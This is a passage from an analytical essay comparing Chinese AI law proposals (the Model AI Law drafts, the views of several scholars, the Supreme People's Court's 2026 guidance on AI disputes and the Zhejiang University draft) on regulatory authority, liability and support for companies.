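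Xu and Zhang would set the level of risk separately for each use. Regulators would consider how many people the AI reaches, how mature it is, how likely accidents are, how far the damage could spread and whose rights are at stake. Self-driving systems might start as high-risk and move to low-risk as the technology and roads improve. Xu and Zhang would prohibit designs that register people or renew subscriptions without their consent, but not ordinary recommendations on the apps Douyin and Taobao.

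Xu and Zhang worry that the EU's ban on subliminal influence could, on a strict reading, cover ordinary recommendations. But the ban applies only when the influence significantly distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. They argue plausibly that high compliance costs would drive companies out of the EU, but they give no figures on investment or product launches. They also give no figures for their surprising claim that China's home market is too small to support strict regulation.

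Their objection to fixed grades affects the Model AI Law less than it might seem, since the authority could remove self-driving systems from the negative list when it updates the list. But their method would make planning harder for companies, because it uses five or more factors without explaining how to weigh them. Zhou wants to avoid this kind of unclear standard.

Sun Xiaoxia (2026), a law professor at Zhejiang University, proposes a larger change in *中国人工智能立法*, an essay in the journal *Twenty-First Century*. Sun argues that AI legislation should start from whether a system suits its task (事), rather than from a list of risks. Both the system's capability (能), or what it can do, and its intelligence (智), or how well it understands and judges, should match the task. In Sun's view, many of today's systems are dangerous because they act well but judge poorly. An opaque, highly autonomous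 model may be acceptable in a game but not in medical diagnosis, while a hospital may be able to use a weaker system that can explain its results.

Because nobody can observe intelligence directly, Sun would test it through reasoning, explanation, transfer to new fields and self-correction. The law would then set different priorities for different fields:

- In courts and education, human judgement would come before efficiency.
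- In medicine and driving, capability and intelligence would both have to meet safety standards.
- In finance and public governance, fairness and proper procedure would come first.
- In media and industry, efficiency could come first, within limits on copyright, accuracy and workers' rights.

Sun criticises the EU for classifying AI mainly by field and by its consequences for fundamental rights, arguing that this could over-regulate immature systems and under-regulate highly autonomous ones. Sun argues from principle and offers no data on either kind of system. Sun also gives the EU too little credit, since the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, as Cheng mentions in the Beihang symposium.

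Part of Sun's case against "risk anxiety" is that people imagine bias, unemployment, privacy breaches and loss of control all happening together, although the combination is less likely than any one of them. That is correct, but a regulator also has to consider the chance that at least one occurs. With five independent risks of 10% each, the chance of all five is 0.001%, while the chance of at least one is about 41%.

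Sun does not mention the Model AI Law, and the essay's risk lists catalogue possible harms rather than activities that need a permit. Sun's approach is therefore compatible with the negative list. An entry on the list could, for example, cover only diagnostic systems that cannot explain their results. The authority would then need a reliable way to test explanations, and Sun does not set a standard for passing such a test.

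## What government and industry should each do

Under version 1.0, in DigiChina's translation, the national AI authority would write the negative list, grant permits, make rules, organise technical standards, watch for new risks, handle complaints, investigate violations and impose fines. If it found a serious risk, it could summon a company and order it to fix the problem, explain itself or hire outside auditors. A company that promised to fix the problem by a deadline could keep operating, unless the authority thought harm was likely.

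Article 12 makes one authority responsible for both developing and managing AI, so the authority would promote the industry it regulates. It would face few outside checks. It would design its own enforcement procedures, and the result of a national security review would be final. Article 12 also leaves open whether the authority would be a new body or part of an existing one.

### One authority or several

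In the Beihang symposium, Zhou Hui defends the single authority as a cure for "nine dragons managing the water", a Chinese expression for several agencies supervising the same thing. In version 2.0, the authority would also set up a committee of ethics experts to study ethical questions and guide companies' ethics reviews.

A single authority reduces overlap only if other agencies give up some of their powers, and version 1.0 of the Model AI Law does not require them to. Other departments would keep their own responsibilities and "closely cooperate". Provinces and large cities would have AI departments too. Companies would still carry out safety evaluations and ethics reviews under "relevant national regulations", which for now means the existing ones. A company that goes through two similar reviews today could still face both, with one more agency overseeing it.

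Cheng Ying, the engineer who co-wrote the Scholars' Draft, also wants a unified system of evaluation and review, and wants the law to make clear which regulators are in charge. But Cheng is more cautious about new institutions and asks only that the law leave room to reform the coordinating bodies. Cheng cites several different foreign approaches. The EU created an AI Office and Spain an AI regulator, while Britain called for stronger central coordination in a white paper because general-purpose models do not fit any one regulator's remit. In the United States, a presidential order provided for a White House AI council. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which supports Cheng's caution about fixing institutions early. The revocation also supports Zhou's position, because a body not created by statute is easy to abolish.

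Dai Xin's proposal in Legal Daily falls between the two, because a law could allocate decisions among government bodies without creating a new one.

Ling Bin and Ma Runyi, both of Peking University Law School, give the fullest defence of the present division of regulatory work. They describe a "matrix" of existing agencies, led by the internet regulator, which also handles whatever the other agencies don't cover. The industry ministry and the police have their own tasks, the central bank watches credit scoring, and the drug regulator oversees medical AI. In their view, this arrangement keeps each sector's expertise and avoids serious gaps and excessive overlap.

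Ling and Ma's evidence shows that the agencies are active. In 2023, for example, they warned or fined several technology companies for breaking the rules on generative AI content. The evidence does not show that the agencies avoid duplicating one another's work, and the companies Cheng cites complain about such duplication. Ling and Ma also say they do not judge which country's model is best, but they call China's version "more forceful and more efficient" than arrangements elsewhere.

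### The regulator as partner

Ling and Ma call the Chinese and British approach "companion" regulation, by analogy with companionate marriage. The government supports companies with guidance, favourable policies and sometimes money, and monitors them closely as they grow. The relationship is close but unequal, since the state still sets the direction. For high-risk uses, China also requires safety assessments and permits in advance, much as the EU does.

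Parts of the Model AI Law fit this description. It has a chapter on supporting the industry, a regulatory sandbox and a list of minor violations that the national AI authority would handle through talks instead of fines. The authority itself fits less well, because Ling and Ma treat reliance on existing agencies as a defining feature of the companion model and associate new AI bodies with the EU.

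Wang and colleagues studied how the present division works in autonomous driving and financial AI. In both sectors, they found that regulators began with local pilots, revised the rules repeatedly and then moved towards national standards, with strict data protection throughout. Ling and Ma report that a number of cities allowed robotaxi trials and that Beijing later passed a local regulation with safety requirements. They add that in February 2025 two national agencies required approval for software updates to self-driving systems and banned carmakers from advertising driver assistance as self-driving. In finance, the central bank issued a standard on the risks of algorithms in 2021.

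Most of the Wang paper's authors also helped draft the Model AI Law, but in their case studies they credit pilots and sector regulators, and they recommend legislating in phases. This fits poorly with the draft's plan to put one authority in charge, although that authority could also run pilots. The two sectors they studied, cars and banking, may also be unusual because both had experienced regulators long before AI arrived. The paper also observes that provincial AI regulations mostly repeat existing provisions without creating new legal norms.

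### What companies would have to do

Version 1.0 divides duties along the supply chain. To prevent discrimination, for example, developers would check training data, labels and models, while providers would monitor the finished product's inputs and outputs. Providers would have to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If an AI product significantly affects people's rights, its users could demand an explanation of how it makes decisions. For AI on the negative list, a person would have to be able to take over at any time.

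The rules on safety incidents show how the parts connect. Suppose an appointment assistant starts to reveal patients' records:

1. The clinic software company that provides the assistant must act at once. It tells users and the authorities what happened, how far the damage reaches and what users can do. It may leave out the notice to users if its measures effectively prevent harm, but the authority can overrule it.
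2. The provider also informs the developer of the underlying model, which must immediately investigate.
3. If the fault arose during development, the developer warns all other providers that use the model and suspends or withdraws it until the problem is solved.
4. The other providers then take their own measures.

This procedure depends on developers knowing who uses their models. That is realistic for a company with paying customers, but hardly realistic for someone who has put a model online for anyone to download.

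Developers of foundation models would also have to help enforce the law, by setting rules for the use of their models and ending service to companies that seriously violate it. A small company could therefore lose its main supplier because of how that supplier interprets the law, and the article gives the company no procedure for objecting.

Cheng thinks current rules put too much responsibility on service providers, who often have little control over the model they use. Cheng would divide liability between the makers of foundation models and those who adapt them, and hold users responsible for their own conduct. According to Zhang Linghan's essay in the symposium, the Scholars' Draft would make the company that adapts a foundation model legally responsible, while the model's maker would owe an appropriate duty of care. The Model AI Law treats makers and adapters more alike. Under Article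 66 of version 1.0, a developer or provider that neglects its duties must pay for the resulting harm to people's rights unless it can prove it was not at fault.

### Reliefs for companies

In exchange for these duties, the later versions offer companies several kinds of relief. Version 2.0 has tax credits for spending on safety, lighter liability for those who offer open-source AI free of charge, and an exemption for those who acted diligently. Version 3.0 strengthens the safe harbour for generative AI, which Zhou and colleagues say is meant particularly for cases in which the cause of the harm is uncertain or many parties contributed to it.

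The tax credits would make safety work cheaper, but they reward spending rather than results, and a start-up that makes no profit may have no tax to reduce. Cheng's tax proposals, by contrast, are meant to help AI companies grow. Larger deductions for research and tax relief for venture investors would benefit these companies whether or not they spent the money on safety.

Zhou Hui does not explain in the symposium what counts as diligence. A related rule in Version 1.0 gives some idea. A company that breaks the law can escape administrative punishment if an evaluation finds that its compliance system meets the standard, and in criminal cases prosecutors may decide not to charge it. A large company with a legal department would pass such an evaluation more easily than a firm of ten people.

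Han Xuzhi goes further than the Model AI Law and would exclude free open-source providers from the AI law altogether. Han argues that they cannot effectively control what others do with their models, and that extra duties would damage the open-source community. That is a good reason not to blame them for every misuse, but a weaker reason to excuse them from testing a model before release, which they can control. Depending on its conditions, the Model AI Law's relief could limit providers' liability for misuse by others while still requiring them to test their models.

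### What companies told Cheng Ying

Cheng's essay comes closest in this debate to offering evidence from companies. Cheng's research found that reviews are duplicated, that small firms know little about the rules, and that most Chinese developers of large models train them on foreign open-source datasets. Their Chinese data comes mainly from local government portals and major news sites, because copyright prevents them from using commercial collections and academic databases.

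Cheng doesn't say how many companies were consulted, when, or what they were asked, so readers can't tell how common these problems are. Cheng works for a research institute under the industry ministry, and companies have a reason to stress their burdens when they talk to such an institute. The complaint about duplicated reviews is still useful because anyone can check it by comparing the two sets of requirements.

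Cheng recommends giving small firms simpler filing with fewer items to register, easier access to sandboxes and help with the cost of testing. Version 2.0 partly addresses this by exempting services with few users from filing, and version 3.0 adds tax incentives and evaluation by third parties. But the exemption depends on the number of users, not the size of the company, so a five-person firm with a popular app would still have to file.

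### Should the market lead?

In the symposium, Zhao Jingwu, another co-author of the Scholars' Draft, and Zhou Ruijue, a postdoctoral researcher at Beihang, argue that an AI law should aim first to promote innovation. They object that risk prevention has become legal scholars' standard approach to AI. Controlling risk, they say, can steer innovation in a better direction, but only indirectly. They want the market to lead and government to assist.

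They would have the government step in where markets fail, and name three such failures:

- A company with no serious competitor may have little reason to improve its product.
- A company with a huge user base may use it to launch inferior products and take resources from rivals.
- Early entrants may keep later ones away from resources that should be open to all.

The government should secure the supply of algorithms, computing power and data. It should fund basic research on algorithms and train specialists, because the market will not provide enough of either.

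The essay criticises scholarship in general and does not name the Model AI Law. The charge of neglect is hard to sustain against either bill. Zheng Zhifeng points out in the same symposium that both have a chapter on promoting AI, organised largely around algorithms, computing power and data. The objection is stronger if it is about priorities, since the Model AI Law's support chapter consists mostly of encouragement, while its other chapters mostly impose obligations. The rule also does not settle much of the disagreement, because someone who wants the market to lead must still decide who pays when a product injures a patient.

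Zhao and Zhou Ruijue also wrote in 2024 that AI's technical risks were stabilizing and fell into familiar types. In 2026, People's Court Daily reported in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* that the officials who drafted the Supreme People's Court's guidance on AI cases still considered the technology to be at an early stage and left some questions open for that reason.

### The court's answer on liability

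The court issued that guidance, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, on 7 September 2026. Its 24 articles rely on existing statutes such as the Civil Code and cover several questions that the Model AI Law also addresses.

| Question | Model AI Law | Supreme People's Court |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove fault? | A company that neglected its duties must prove it was not at fault (1.0) | Normally the injured person, unless another law shifts the burden |
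| Generated content that harms someone | Safe harbour for providers that meet set conditions (3.0) | For harm to reputation, privacy and similar rights, the provider is liable if it fails to act promptly after notice |
| Free open-source AI | Reduced or no liability under certain conditions (2.0) | Possible exemption for code modules whose functions and risks the developer has disclosed |
| Training on copyrighted works | Statutory licences and fair use (2.0) | No rule yet |

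The court's rules on proving fault are easier on companies than the Model AI Law's. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University welcomed this in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), because a company that has done nothing wrong need not fear being held liable. Shen said the most disputed issue during drafting was whether rules would hold back technology and industry. People's Court Daily reports that members of the court's adjudication committee also had the opposite worry, and wanted judges to restrain the profit motive of developers and providers and make them take more responsibility for safety.

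The notice rule is a compromise between these concerns. Before the guidance, one court had cleared a provider whose AI produced false information, while another had held a provider liable after its AI invented a criminal accusation. A court official quoted in Beijing News's *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) said that providers cannot foresee every prompt or check every answer, but can act once someone complains. Cheng had recommended such a rule in 2024. The rule works less well for people who never learn what a chatbot has told others about them.

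Copyright cases follow a different rule. A company cannot escape liability simply because AI produced the content, and judges must consider how much control the company had. The copyright holder must first show that the AI produced the content and that it is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how its model works, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). This partly addresses the problem behind Article 66, which is that the company holds most of the evidence.

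The open-source exemption is narrower than Han's. Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) summarises a commentary in which the court's staff justify the exemption on the grounds that developers who charge nothing do not profit from the licence and generally have little control over later use. However, the clearest protection covers "some code modules", and it is uncertain whether a complete model would qualify. For other open-source software, judges would weigh the licence, the safety measures and how much the developer disclosed.

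The court did not decide whether AI-generated content can be a protected work, or whether developers may train models on works without permission. Supporters of free training compare it to human learning and say that millions of separate licences would cost too much. Opponents reply that models can reproduce works or compete with them, and that the current rules on fair use do not permit training. If they are right about the current rules, only new legislation can permit such training, and the Model AI Law offers one way to do it. A court also cannot create tax credits, merge two ministries' reviews or set up a national AI authority.

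The guidance nevertheless supports Zhi Zhenfeng's view that China can make progress before it has a unified law. Zhi had listed clearer liability for developers, providers and users as a task for the next three to five years, and the court addressed part of this two months after the interview appeared.

### The Zhejiang University draft

In October 2026, Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School and three research institutes became the third group to publish an expert draft, which they call version 1.0. It has eight chapters, and five rounds of revision over nearly six months cut it from 174 articles to 99, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). In an interview with the newspaper, Sun Xiaoxia again traced AI's risks to a mismatch between capability, intelligence and task, but said that simply restricting the technology was not the answer.

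Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the Zhejiang University draft protects users' rights and responds to three complaints from companies: repeated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small firms. The complaints about repeated work and small firms closely match what Cheng reported in 2024, which suggests that these problems have lasted. The complaint about procedures before launch counts against the Model AI Law's permits, although most Chinese companies' experience so far is with filing and safety assessments rather than permits. Caixin adds that the draft is meant to address training on an illustrator's work without permission, one of the questions the court left open.

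The scholars' description does not yet show that the draft would make compliance easier. Merging model evaluations with ethics reviews would save companies work. A general instruction to ministries to coordinate would add little to Article 12 of the Model AI Law, which already directs them to cooperate.
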